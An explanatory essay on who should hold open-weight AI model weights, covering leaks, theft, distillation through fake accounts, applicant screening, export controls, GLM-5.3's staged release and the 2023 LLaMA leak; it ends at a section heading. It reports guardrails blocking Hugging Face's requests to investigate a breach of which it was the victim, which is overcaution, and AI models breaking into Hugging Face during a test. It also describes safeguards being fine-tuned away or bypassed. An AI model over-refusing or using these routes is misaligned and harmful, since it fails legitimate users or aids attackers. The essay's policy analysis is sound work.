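# Who should have access to open-weight AI models, and what follows if weights leak or are stolen

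## What open weights are and why their release cannot be undone

An open-weight AI model is one whose weights anyone can download. The weights are the numbers set during training, and anyone who has them can run and change the model without asking the provider, the organisation that trained it. The provider of a closed model keeps the weights, and everyone else uses the model through the provider's app or programming interface. DeepSeek and Alibaba in China, and Meta and OpenAI in the United States, have published open-weight models. Anthropic keeps its Claude models closed, as OpenAI does with most of its own.

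Open weights let a hospital run a model on its own computers, so patient records never leave the building. They also let a small team adapt a model to a language that no large company serves. But they give the same freedom to someone who wants help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Providers therefore have to decide who gets the weights, and account for people who get them anyway through leaks or theft.

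### The file and its holder

A language model turns text into numbers, puts those numbers through a long series of multiplications and additions, and uses the result to predict the next piece of text. The weights are, roughly, the multipliers. They start out close to random, and training adjusts them repeatedly until the predictions are good. After that they stay fixed. Running the model also requires code that carries out the operations in the right order, but that code is short, and free software libraries supply it for most well-known models.

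GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai published in August 2026, shows how large such a file can be. The model's record on the download site Hugging Face, Z.ai's *GLM-5.3* (2026), lists 753,329,940,480 weights. Z.ai's headline figure for the model family is 744 billion, but the research firm SemiAnalysis gets the larger number by counting what is in the files. Nearly all of the weights take up one byte each, and about 2.1 billion take up two. The total is 755.4 GB, close to the 755.7 GB that Hugging Face stores in 141 pieces. The whole model fits on a one-terabyte disk, and a connection of one gigabit per second can transfer it in about an hour and forty minutes.

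The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. The weights are most of what that money buys, but copying them costs only about as much as the disk used to store the copy.

Running the copy costs a good deal more. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between whether a model is available and whether people can actually use it, and gives a rule of thumb that a model needs about 20% more memory to run than its weights take up. For GLM-5.3 that comes to roughly 907 GB. Eight of Nvidia's H200 chips have 1,128 GB between them and cost about $256,000 at the paper's prices, before servers and electricity. Renting chips is often easier. Not everyone who can download one of the largest models can therefore run it at home, which keeps out the merely curious.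 It does much less to keep out a determined actor, meaning a person, group or state that wants a model for harm and will spend money, time and skill to get one.

People who use a model through an interface send text to the provider's computers and get text back, without ever handling the weights. The provider can log the exchange, screen both the request and the answer, limit how many requests an account makes, and close the account. It can also withdraw the service if a new danger turns up, as Brammer (2023) points out in *How Does Access Impact Risk?*, a study for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank. Some providers let customers fine-tune a model (train it further on their own examples) through the interface, but this happens on the provider's machines and under its rules.

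Anyone who holds a model's weights can use the model without going through anyone else. They can fine-tune it on anything, shrink it to run on cheaper hardware, keep the same version for ten years, or pass it on. The provider's filters and monitoring are separate programs on its own servers, so they are not part of the download. The model does keep the refusals that the provider trained into it, but the holder can train them out.

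DeepSeek based a release policy on this difference in December 2026. According to Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026), a Brazilian news report, DeepSeek requires separate approval to publish a model's weights, even if it has already approved the model for its website or interface. Before approving the download, DeepSeek intends to test the model with the service's protections switched off, because anyone who downloads it would have it without them.

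### From internal use to unrestricted download

"Open" and "closed" are the two ends of a range. Brammer lists seven levels of access, including a separate one for downloads that require approval. Bengio and colleagues also list seven, but they divide downloadable models by whether the data and code are also released and under what licence. Four arrangements matter for the question of who holds the weights.

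| Arrangement | Where the weights are | What outsiders can do | What the provider can still take back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | The provider's machines | Nothing, or read a paper about the model | Everything |
| Interface access | The provider's machines | Send requests and receive answers; sometimes fine-tune on the provider's terms | Any user's access, at any time |
| Gated download | The machines of applicants who gave their details, accepted terms or won approval | Run and alter the model, within terms that are hard to enforce | Future approvals; existing copies only if the holders cooperate |
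| Unrestricted download | Anyone's machine | Run, alter and redistribute the model | The provider's own download page |

In a staged release, the provider moves along this range over time, giving the model to successively wider groups and running tests between the stages. OpenAI did a version of this in 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model. It published a small version with 124 million weights in February and larger ones over the following nine months, ending with 1.5 billion weights in November. Brammer credits the delay with giving researchers time to study the risks of each version before the next one came out. Spheron, a company that sells computing time on graphics chips, reports that Z.ai did something similar with GLM-5.3, opening the interface on 14 August 2026 and holding the weights back for about two weeks of safety evaluation and hardening. Spheron says Z.ai did this because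 the model had learned to plan multi-step computer break-ins, which Z.ai had not set out to train.

Most downloadable models are not open source, although people often call them that. Open-source software comes with its source code and a permissive licence. Bengio and colleagues note that Meta's Llama models come with restrictive licence terms and without the training code. The distinction hardly matters for misuse, because the weights are enough to run and alter the model. It matters more to scientists, who may need the training data to find out why a model behaves as it does.

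### Five properties of open weights

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual account of what changes when a model moves to the bottom row of the table. It lists five properties that set open-weight models apart from closed ones.

1. Access is broader. Providers can attach conditions about who may have the weights, but they struggle to verify or enforce them, as Meta found with its first LLaMA model in March 2023. Skill and computing power still limit who can make use of the file.
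2. Users can customise the model far more. They can fine-tune it, store its numbers at lower precision, or cut parts out. That includes fine-tuning away whatever the provider did to make it refuse harmful requests. (Kapoor and colleagues add that closed models have a similar weakness where the provider sells fine-tuning.)
3. Users can run and adapt the model locally, so they need not send sensitive data to anyone. Health care and finance care about this a great deal.
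4. The provider cannot recall the model. It can ask download sites to stop serving the file, but it has no way to revoke the copies people already have, and they can go on sharing those from one computer to another.
5. The provider cannot monitor or moderate use. It sees nothing of what happens on a private machine, and by default nothing of what happens on rented cloud servers either. Companies that specialise in hosting models do know which models they are running, so a provider could agree some monitoring with them.

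Kapoor and colleagues derive the benefits of openness from the same properties. Customisation lets people outside a few companies decide what counts as acceptable behaviour in a model. The lack of recall helps research, because an open model stays available to any laboratory that kept the file. Closed providers regularly retire old models, and nobody can then repeat the experiments that relied on them. But a provider cannot restrict these benefits to well-meaning users, and the lack of recall makes the other four properties permanent.

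### Why access can widen but not narrow

A provider can widen access to a model in stages without anyone's help. It can keep the model internal for a year, then offer it through an interface, then approve some downloads, then publish the weights, and each step leaves the next one open. After publication, it can narrow access again only if every holder deletes every copy, including holders it doesn't know about.

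The chance of getting every copy deleted falls quickly as the number of holders grows. Suppose, for illustration, that a provider asks everyone who has its weights to delete them, and each holder independently complies with a probability of 99%. With 50 holders, the chance that no copy survives is 0.99^50, or about 60%. With 1,000 holders, it is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. Even these estimates are optimistic, because people who want the model for something the provider would forbid have the most reason to keep it. The Hugging Face record of *GLM-5.3* showed 442,064 downloads. The number of people behind that figure is surely smaller, but still far more than a provider could follow up with.

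Some of the copies are also public. For instance, a third party, JANGQ-AI, has published *GLM-5.3-FP8*, a converted version of Z.ai's model that is about 756 GB and comes with its own instructions for running it. That copy would still be available if Z.ai took its own page down.

DeepSeek had the same problem, on a smaller scale, with its policy document. According to *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), a report from the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网), DeepSeek posted the document on the evening of 3 December, and it was gone from the company's website by the next day. Guancha could still describe its contents because users had saved copies and posted them on social media.

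*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) calls open-weight releases "one-directional". Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, produced the framework with Z.ai, which releases open-weight models, so the point does not come only from people who would like fewer of them. The framework adds that standard advice on managing AI risk assumes a provider can restrict access, monitor use and roll back a bad release, and an open-weight provider has given up all three. Flaws are also harder to fix. The provider of a closed model can correct a flaw for all users at once, but an open-weight provider can only publish a corrected version, and people who want to keep the flaw can go on using the old file.

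Bengio and colleagues think that removing a model from the big hosting sites is a significant barrier for many casual misusers, though motivated ones will find a copy elsewhere. A released model can also become less dangerous as defences improve and newer models make its capabilities less unusual. Neither of these restores the provider's control. A provider that withholds a harmless model by mistake can publish it next month and lose only a month's use, but one that publishes a dangerous model by mistake cannot take it back.

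### Four ways out of a provider's control

Weights, or the abilities in them, can also get out against the provider's wishes. How they get out matters a lot, because it largely determines who ends up with the model. The following four examples are invented.

A leak comes from someone who was allowed to hold the weights. Suppose a provider approves a university laboratory for a gated download, and a doctoral student there, who thinks all research should be public, puts the files on a file-sharing network. Within a day anyone can download them. Leakers usually post the weights openly, since they tend to want them to be public and gain nothing by being the only other person who has them, and this means the provider finds out quickly.

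Theft occurs when an intruder, or an insider acting without permission, copies the weights. Suppose an intelligence service obtains a contractor's password and copies the weights out of a data centre in small portions over six weeks. The service has good reasons to keep the model private, because the model is worth more to it while rivals lack it, and publication would alert the provider to the breach. The provider may never find out. Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. That is some evidence that such thefts were rare, but a competent thief who kept the weights private would leave no public record. How hard weights are to steal depends on the provider's security.

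Weights can be released by accident. Suppose an engineer at a partner company uploads the weights for a launch next week, sets the page to public instead of private, and notices three hours later. By then, nobody may have downloaded the model, or two hundred people could have. The host's logs may give the provider a rough count, but they won't show what those people did with the file afterwards, and only one of them has to repost it for it to be available again.

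An outsider can reconstruct a model through its interface without obtaining the weights. Say a rival company opens 5,000 accounts under false names, sends a closed model several million questions, and trains its own model on the answers. This is distillation, which providers also use legitimately to make small, cheap versions of their own large models. The rival ends up with a different file that has some of the original's abilities, probably not all, and whatever safeguards the rival chooses to add. It can keep that file, sell access to it, or publish it as an open-weight model. (Solaiman and colleagues mention that attackers can also use an interface to extract information about the model itself.) Even interface access is not fully reversible, because closing the accounts stops further questions but doesn't remove the answers the rival has already collected.

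These routes can follow one another. For example, a government could steal the weights, and its copy could then leak to the public.

The subject therefore raises questions both about who should have access to the weights and about what to do about those who were not given it. Access rules, however good, affect only those who apply, and the intelligence service in the example above would not have applied. Security measures do not settle whether the university laboratory should have had the weights in the first place. The answers affect each other because the file can leak from any approved recipient, so a provider that approves fifty laboratories is relying on the security and loyalty of all fifty. A provider that allows unrestricted download has given access to everyone, including the determined actor, and can no longer assume that outsiders will misuse the model only if its defences fail.

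## Criteria for choosing who may have the weights

A provider that wants to share weights without publishing them has to choose among the people who ask. Ideally it would refuse the few who want to use the model for harm and approve everyone else. Mistakes do less damage when people use the model through an interface, because the provider can close an account that turns out badly. The provider can't take back downloaded weights, so an applicant for a download only has to look trustworthy at the time of the decision.

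### What a provider can check about an applicant

The most basic requirement is proof of identity. A provider can ask for a passport scan and a live photograph, or settle for a payment card and a phone number. These checks deter people who would misuse the weights only if they could stay anonymous, and they stop anyone the provider has refused from reapplying under the same name. But a passport doesn't show what its owner intends, and determined actors can buy stolen documents or pay someone with a clean record to apply on their behalf. The checks also wrongly turn away people without accepted papers, such as refugees, and people with good reasons to stay unnamed, such as a researcher who studies her own government's surveillance.

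Institutional affiliation is almost as easy to check. Confirming a university email address takes seconds, and phoning the department takes a few minutes. Requiring an affiliation keeps out people acting alone, who may be the ones a model would help most, since a state weapons programme has its own experts. Attackers can get round the requirement by hijacking a real university account or registering a company with a plausible website. It also doesn't stop dangerous people who work at respected institutions. The US Justice Department concluded that the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people, came from Bruce Ivins, a senior scientist at the Army's own biodefence laboratory. The requirement would also exclude many freelance security researchers and volunteer maintainers of open-source software, who find and fix a lot of bugs but have no institution to name.

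A provider can also ask what the applicant wants the model for and compare the answer with the applicant's published work. That catches careless applicants, but a liar only needs a believable research plan, which a language model can write. Honest and harmful purposes often involve the same work. The Standard's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests* (2026), a Reuters report, notes that turning discovered flaws into working attacks is a standard part of defensive security research. A company testing its own network and a gang planning to break into another could therefore submit the same description.

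Filters that infer a user's purpose from the request have the same problem. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the guardrails on leading American models blocked Hugging Face's requests even though it was the victim, and it then investigated the breach with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai.

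One criterion is whether an applicant can keep the weights secure, which depends more on competence than intent. The provider can send a security questionnaire, ask for an audit certificate, or require that the weights stay on machines with no internet connection. These checks exclude well-meaning laboratories with poor security practices, such as shared passwords, but not hostile intelligence services, which would protect the weights well. Applicants can also exaggerate their security because few providers will send an inspector. The honest applicants who fail are mostly small laboratories that can't afford security staff.

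Security matters more as the number of recipients grows. If each recipient has a 1-in-10,000 chance of leaking the weights in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak that year is about 0.5% with 50 recipients and about 61% with 9,500.

Lastly, a provider can restrict the weights to applicants who would have something to lose if they misused them. The contract can make the applicant liable, and the provider can also require a senior official of the institution to sign, as the US National Institutes of Health does for sensitive human genetic data. This discourages people with careers and assets, but has little effect on a shell company or on a government agency that no foreign court can reach. Holding anyone to account also requires tracing the harm to a particular copy, which is hard if the model ran on a private machine. This criterion also disadvantages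 individuals, since few of them have an employer willing to sign for them.

### Nationality, location and export controls

Providers can estimate an applicant's location from their internet address and check their nationality on a passport. But applicants can hide their location with a virtual private network and get around the nationality check by using a front company or a recruited go-between. A nationality rule also admits any criminal with an accepted passport and refuses people such as an Iranian cancer researcher in Toronto. Such rules appeal mainly to governments, which worry about rival states and can already use export law against them.

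In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the US Commerce Department's Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion created a licence requirement for exporting the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, a threshold aimed at the largest models then in development. The rule was easier to satisfy for companies headquartered in the United States or 18 allied countries. Published weights were exempt regardless of size, in line with a much older principle that US export rules do not cover technology already available to the public.

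Under the exemption, an American company would have needed a licence to send the weights of such a model to a single partner in India, but not to publish them to the whole world. The exemption was practical, because no official can control the export of a file that anyone can download. But it meant that the rule applied only to companies that were already keeping their weights private. The Commerce Department announced the rule's withdrawal on 13 May 2025, two days before companies would have had to comply with most of it.

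By 2026 the department was also issuing orders to individual companies. On 12 June it told Anthropic that the company needed a licence to export Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. Khawam (2026) recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that Anthropic could not verify each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers worldwide, including Americans, whom the order did not cover.

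The order restricted the use of a hosted model and involved no transfer of weights. It did not apply to other companies' models. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* (2026), an article from the online teaching company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the restriction. GLM-5.2 ranked third on one leaderboard, behind Fable 5 and another Claude model, and its weights were open to people of any nationality.

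The US position on open weights was unsettled in the autumn of 2026. Axios reported in August that the Trump administration appeared to be considering ways to regulate open models as they caught up with closed ones. Khawam argued in late September that export controls could still reduce the risks, but only if applied at the right chokepoints, because developers lose control of the weights once they publish them. Controls on American exporters would not stop a Chinese company from publishing its own model.

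### Forms, gated repositories and licences

Model owners usually apply these criteria through an application form. Hugging Face has a built-in version called a gated repository. To request access, a user has to log in, agree to share their username and email address with the model's owner, and answer any questions the owner has added. The owner can approve everyone automatically or review each request by hand. For its Llama models, Meta has asked for a name, date of birth, country, affiliation and job title.

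The form takes little work to set up. Z.ai recruited security partners for GLM-5.3 through a Google Form, for example, and a Hugging Face user rebuilt that form as *GLM-5.3 Cybersecurity Partnership Program*, a demonstration repository with manual review. Reviewing the requests takes much more work. Spending ten minutes on each of 10,000 applications would take about 1,670 hours, or most of a year's work for one person, and ten minutes isn't long enough to call an applicant's department. Automatic approval takes no reviewer time, but nobody checks what applicants enter.

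The owner of a gated repository can withdraw someone's permission, which stops further downloads but does not delete the copy that person already has. Anyone with a copy can also upload it somewhere where no approval is needed, as happened soon after Meta sent its first LLaMA model to approved researchers in 2023.

Licence terms instead let anyone download the file but make some uses unlawful. Meta granted no rights to the image-reading versions of Llama 3.2 to people living in the European Union or companies based there. Companies with more than 700 million monthly users needed separate permission from Meta to use any of the Llama 3 models. Such terms work well on large companies, whose lawyers read them and whose breaches are easy to see. They are unlikely to deter criminal groups that already plan to break more serious laws than copyright.

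Such restrictions have also become less common. *Latest open artifacts (#24)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) describes a period when custom licences were "all the rage". DeepSeek then moved from its own licence to the MIT licence, a permissive software licence, with its R1 model, and many Chinese companies followed in 2025 with MIT or the similar Apache 2.0. Brand and Lambert see Western companies also adopting open licences in 2026. A provider that wants to restrict use through its licence therefore competes with others that don't.

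### Managed access to biological tools

Biologists use AI models that predict the shapes of proteins or propose new ones, and a few of these models could plausibly help someone make a pathogen or toxin more dangerous. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, has promoted managed access for such tools, with stricter checks for more hazardous ones. Tools with little potential for harm could stay open to everyone, but only verified users with a legitimate need would get access to one that could help redesign a virus, possibly through an interface that records what they do.

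Screening is more practical for a virus-design tool than for a general language model because the people with a real use for it number in the thousands rather than the hundreds of millions. Most work in institutions that already have biosafety committees, so a reviewer can reasonably ask for the committee's approval. A determined actor who gets past the provider's screen still has to make the organism, which usually means buying DNA from a supplier that may also screen its customers.

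In November 2024, Google DeepMind published the code for AlphaFold 3, a model that predicts how proteins bind to DNA, drugs and other molecules. It shares the weights only on request, for non-commercial use, and at its own discretion. These terms seem meant more to protect commercial interests than to prevent misuse, since they exclude drug companies and include no serious test for biological risk. That same month, a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology released Boltz-1, which has similar accuracy and a licence that allows any use. An access rule for a biological tool therefore keeps the ability scarce only if other developers follow the rule or the tool is hard to reproduce.

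These tools are also small, and many run on a single graphics chip. A lack of computing power keeps some people from using a stolen or leaked language model, but it gives almost no protection here.

### Vetted access to closed models

Anthropic and OpenAI use the same criteria to decide who may use models that they keep on their own machines. The Standard describes Mythos 5 as a version of Fable 5 with its cybersecurity safeguards removed, which Anthropic offers only to vetted organisations. An earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, went to a consortium of mostly large companies under Project Glasswing. OpenAI reserved the full cyber functions of GPT-6 Astra for a small group of testers in September 2026, and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

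A mistaken approval does less damage when the provider hosts the model. If a vetted company turns out to have a criminal on its staff, the provider can see the requests, close the account and tell the company. It can also approve someone for a month, or for one kind of task, and extend the permission if all goes well. The June shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shows that a provider can withdraw a hosted model completely. Every customer lost the models at once through no fault of their own, which also shows why some users prefer to have their own copy of the weights.

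Vetting users of a closed model only denies people something if they can't get the same ability elsewhere. In tests that Anthropic ran in September 2026, GLM-5.3 built complete working attacks on the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code in 50 of 410 attempts, and Mythos Preview did so in 56 (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*). An organisation that Anthropic had refused could therefore have downloaded a model nearly as good at this task. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, which makes GLM-5.3, and has an interest in publicising the danger of open models, but Z.ai's own figures also put GLM-5.3 well ahead of earlier open models. The same figures put it well behind the newer Mythos 5, so restricting Mythos 5 still withheld abilities that people couldn't get from GLM-5.3.

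### The staged release of GLM-5.3

Z.ai tried to combine a screen with an open release. In its documentation for *GLM-5.3*, the company reports that it added tasks about finding software flaws to the model's training, and that the model's hacking skills then grew faster than expected. On ExploitBench, which measures progress in building attacks on real flaws, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%, compared with 24.4% for GLM-5.2 and 78.0% for Mythos 5.

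The weights were due about two weeks after the announcement of 14 August 2026, and selected launch partners would get access first. Axios describes them as security partners who used the model in controlled environments. According to The Standard, only verified users of a "trusted access" programme would get the most sensitive cyber functions.

Ordinary customers still had access in the meantime. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* (2026), also from DeepLearning.AI, lists subscriptions from $18 a month and paid access through the interface while the weights were still unreleased. The accounts are consistent if ordinary customers used the model with Z.ai's filters in place and the two-week restriction covered the weights and the sensitive functions.

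The Italian technology company Noze says in its review of *GLM-5.3* that Z.ai published the weights on 25 August, three days ahead of schedule. Noze counted 94,403 downloads of the main model by 2 September. Anyone could now get the whole model without applying, including people who had failed to get into the trusted access programme. According to Axios, Z.ai acknowledged in its launch post that it would not be able to control how people changed or used the model.

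#### The licence clause

One check remained after the two weeks. Noze explains that Z.ai's licence follows the MIT text almost word for word but adds a condition for companies that sell access to the model as a service. If such a company and its affiliates have had more than $10 billion in revenue over any twelve consecutive months, it must pass a Z.ai security review before any commercial use, and Z.ai decides what the review covers. Companies that build the model into a specific product for end users, or that only pass requests on to another host, are exempt.

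In practice, the review requirement affects the handful of very large cloud companies. They are unlikely to use GLM-5.3 for crime, but their customers might, and a review could require a host to watch for misuse. That would restore some of the monitoring that Z.ai gave up by publishing the weights. But small companies need no review, and a criminal looking for a hosted copy would prefer a small company with no abuse team. Z.ai may have included the clause as much for commercial reasons as for security, since it gives Z.ai some control over its largest potential competitors in selling GLM-5.3.

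The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash has no such clause, because Z.ai released it under the plain MIT licence. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes the Flash weights as already out while the main model's were still due. Flash was also far more popular, with 441,348 downloads by 2 September on Noze's count. Like the main model, it had serious cyber abilities. Kumari reports that Anthropic's testers used it to combine two known flaws, one of them a recent Chrome flaw, into a working attack, which took 20 minutes of human attention and cost $20.40.

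#### What two weeks can do

A short delay is most useful to defenders who can act on it. Launch partners could run the model on their own code and start fixing flaws before attackers had it. Z.ai and several Chinese security teams had started earlier, with GLM-5.2, and had found 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects, counted after expert review. But two weeks is a short time for repairs. Google's Project Zero, which searches for security flaws, normally gives software makers 90 days to fix a flaw before it publishes the details, and users then have to install the fix. Some of the flaws Z.ai reported were decades old, in projects whose volunteer maintainers may not reply within two weeks.

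The delay also gave Z.ai time to strengthen the model's refusals. But the security company Irregular later found that GLM-5.3 refused none of the offensive tasks in its tests, according to Reuters' *Chinese AI model completes complex cyberattacks in tests, raises concerns* (2026). Anthropic found that fairly simple techniques got past the model's safeguards. Z.ai's other protections, which screen requests and monitor the model's work, do not come with the download.

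Finally, two weeks of testing could have shown that the weights should not be released at all. But Z.ai named the approximate date before finishing the assessments, which suggests that it expected them to change the safeguards but not the decision to release. It would have done better to set a condition instead of a date, such as publishing once the maintainers of the most widely used projects had fixed the serious flaws, or after 90 days if they had not.

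This may still have been the first time a Chinese laboratory publicly cited safety as its reason for delaying a release of weights. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Reuters he knew of no earlier case, though he is not neutral, because Concordia works with Z.ai on risk management. A company that has delayed once for safety will find it easier to delay for longer next time.

### Ten malicious applicants in ten thousand

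An example helps explain why screening works much better for interfaces than for downloads. Suppose 10,000 people apply for a model's weights and 10 of them are malicious. The provider has a good screen that catches 90% of the malicious applicants and wrongly rejects 5% of the others. On average, it stops nine malicious applicants and admits one. It also turns away about 500 legitimate applicants (5% of 9,990).

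For a hosted model, this would be a success. The screen reduces the malicious share from one in 1,000 applicants to about one in 9,500 users, so the provider has far less misuse to look for and can close the remaining malicious account when it finds it. With weights, one mistaken approval can be enough to defeat the screen, because the person who gets through permanently has a complete copy and can give it to the nine who were refused.

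For a download, the better measure of a screen is therefore the probability that it admits nobody malicious. If the screen catches each of the ten malicious applicants independently with a probability of 90%, it has a 0.9^10, or about 35%, chance of catching them all. To raise that to 95%, the provider would need to catch each one with a probability of about 99.5%. A screen that strict would probably reject many more honest applicants. If it rejected 30% of them, about 3,000 legitimate applicants would be denied the weights.

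These figures hold only if each malicious person applies once. Someone with 22 false identities, each with an independent 10% chance of approval, has about a 90% chance of getting at least one copy. Real attempts wouldn't be fully independent, because a reviewer may notice similarities between applications. But people who keep trying are also likely to have learned what reviewers look for.

A rejection is also weak evidence that the person rejected is malicious. Only 9 of the roughly 509 people the first screen turns away are malicious, so a provider that shared its list of refusals with other companies would mostly be sharing the names of innocent people.

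### The case for screening anyway, and who pays for it

Screening applicants can still be worthwhile if it deters some malicious people from applying. Many would never apply under their real names, and casual misusers tend to give up when a form asks for a passport. The provider then faces fewer attempts, though a larger share come from capable people. Whether this matters depends on the harm. Deterring most petty fraudsters prevents most of the damage if the main worry is thousands of them, but deterring everyone else achieves little if the main worry is one group building a biological weapon.

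Knowing who has the weights also helps after a leak. A provider can make tiny changes to the weights, in a different pattern for each recipient, so that it can trace a leaked copy to the recipient it came from. Further training may blur the pattern, and two recipients can compare their copies to find and remove some of the changes. But most careless recipients won't do this, and people who know they could lose their job over a leak have a reason to store the file securely. A provider that has only recipients' email addresses gets much less of this benefit.

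A screened release also gives defenders time. Even if the file gets out after only six months, they will have had that long to prepare with the model in hand. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology estimated that GLM-5.3 was about four months behind the leading American systems. A four-month delay would therefore have roughly doubled the time between the first closed model with such abilities and the first open one, whereas the two-week delay added about an eighth.

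The 500 wrongful rejections in the example would fall unevenly across the 9,990 legitimate applicants. If 1,000 of those applicants come from small universities in countries the reviewers know little about, or have no institution at all, and reviewers reject 40% of them because they can't confirm their details, this group accounts for 400 of the 500 mistakes. The other 8,990 applicants, from places the reviewers recognise, face a rejection rate of only 1.1%. The provider could truthfully advertise a 5% error rate while rejecting 40% of legitimate applicants from the places with the least money to build their own model.

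Z.ai made a version of this objection when it launched GLM-5.3. According to The Standard, it argued that advanced defensive tools should reach open-source developers and smaller security teams, and not depend on a few closed-model companies. The argument suits Z.ai commercially, but it is fair. A clinic in Nairobi runs software with the same flaws as a Boston hospital's, but its IT staff are less likely to have a contact at Anthropic.

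Providers could make the screen fairer without dropping it. They could let applicants appeal, pay reviewers who know the regions concerned, or accept a recommendation from a national academy of science in place of a famous employer. They could also offer interface access to people they can't verify well enough for a download, and close the accounts of those who misuse it. Interface access would be enough for many uses, but not for work on patient records that can't leave the building, and it would leave foreign users exposed to another order like the one of 12 June. Each extra route to approval also gives a determined actor another way to get the weights, so a provider that adds these routes should expect the file to reach more people than it approved.

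## Leaks by approved recipients and accidental releases

Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA models only to people it had approved, but the weights were public about a week later. The case shaped much of the later argument about access.

### LLaMA, February to July 2023

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023 as four language models with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion weights. It wanted outsiders to study problems such as bias and made-up answers, but limited access to prevent misuse. Meta said in *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) that it would grant access "on a case-by-case basis". Academics, people in government and civil society, and industrial research laboratories could apply, and the licence ruled out commercial use. Successful applicants received a download link.

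On 3 March someone posted a torrent of the models on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Torrent users download pieces of a file from one another, so no central website has to host it. According to *Meta's powerful AI language model has leaked online* in The Verge, the engineer Matthew Di Ferrante compared the files with Meta's official ones and found that they matched. CyberScoop reported that someone had proposed adding the torrent link to Meta's research page on GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

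Shawn Presser, an independent researcher who posts as shawwn (2023), described how he kept the leaked models available after Meta shut off a download link. The torrent was going to take him more than 16 hours, so he looked through the pieces he already had. One of them contained the download link that Meta had sent to the leaker, and it still worked. Meta's servers delivered the models at 220 MB per second, fast enough to download all four in about 18 minutes (about 236 GB at two bytes per weight). Presser told everyone about the link, and Meta shut it off within two hours. He then spent 90 minutes putting a full copy on Cloudflare, a hosting service that charged nothing for outgoing traffic, and changed his download script to use it. He assumed that thousands of people got the models that way.

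Meta also sent takedown requests. In *Legal issue(s)*, a Hugging Face employee, osanseviero, announced one of them and asked Meta and the uploader to explain their positions in public. Meta sent GitHub its *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023) on 20 March, 17 days after the torrent appeared. The notice listed only the address of Presser's download script, but GitHub applied it to 403 repositories because other users had copied the script and Meta's agent claimed that most of the copies infringed too. But the script only fetched the weights from elsewhere, and people could still use the torrent without it.

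By then people were already adapting the models. On 10 March the programmer Georgi Gerganov published llama.cpp, which could run the smallest LLaMA model on a laptop. Presser had predicted on 6 March that somebody would turn LLaMA into something like ChatGPT within about a year, or two at most. A week later, researchers at Stanford University published Alpaca, which they had made by fine-tuning the smallest model to follow instructions. Alpaca was cruder than ChatGPT, and Stanford soon took its public demonstration offline, but the project showed that a provider shouldn't count on a raw model staying hard to use.

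On 6 June 2023, U.S. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Mark Zuckerberg about the leak. They asked how many researchers Meta had approved, how it had vetted them, and whether it had considered giving them an interface or a restricted environment on its own machines instead. They thought Meta should have known the model would spread. They also complained that LLaMA would write a begging letter in the name of someone's son, which ChatGPT refused to do. Zuckerberg declined to comment beyond reaffirming Meta's commitment to open science, according to VentureBeat's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat*.

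Six weeks later Meta widened access further. Its *Llama 2 Community License Agreement* (2023), dated 18 July, covers the use, modification and distribution of the next generation of models. Meta still had people fill in a form but no longer restricted the download to researchers.

### What people inferred from the leak

Meta's approval process kept the LLaMA weights private for about a week, and the company's attempts to remove the leaked copies failed. Many claims about the case go beyond these facts.

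Even the leaker's identity is uncertain. Presser expected Meta to find the person by comparing the link in the torrent with its list of links. That would show whose link it was, but the owner could have forwarded it to a friend or lost control of an email account. Meta said only that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process", which could also describe an applicant who gave false details. It refused to answer The Verge's questions about where the leak came from.

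The leak is also poor evidence that Meta vetted people carelessly, because the number of approvals isn't public. One bad approval out of 50 would suggest weak vetting, but one out of 5,000 would be a fairly good result.

The Decoder's *Meta's LLaMA leak* treated the leak as a sign that secure deployment of AI was unrealistic. One leak shows that a gated download can fail, but not how often this happens, because downloads that don't leak rarely make the news. It is even weaker evidence that all weights will eventually leak, including those that a provider never sends to anyone.

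There was little evidence at the time for predictions of harm. The security researcher Jeffrey Ladish expected "loads of personalized spam and phishing attempts". Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, whom The Verge also quoted, pointed out that people had for some time been predicting a wave of malicious use of language models, but that there didn't seem to be any documented cases. Three months after the leak, the senators' examples of what people had done with LLaMA were automated conversations on the dating app Tinder and Alpaca's wrong answers. Some misuse could have gone unnoticed, though, because recipients can't tell from a phishing email which model wrote it.

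Meta favoured openness before the leak, and Fortune's *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate over open or closed A.I* (2023) reported within days of the leak that the company would keep its open research practices. The leak may have made open release an easier decision by showing how much demand there was, but the order of events doesn't prove that the leak influenced Meta.

### Three releases that went wrong in 2024

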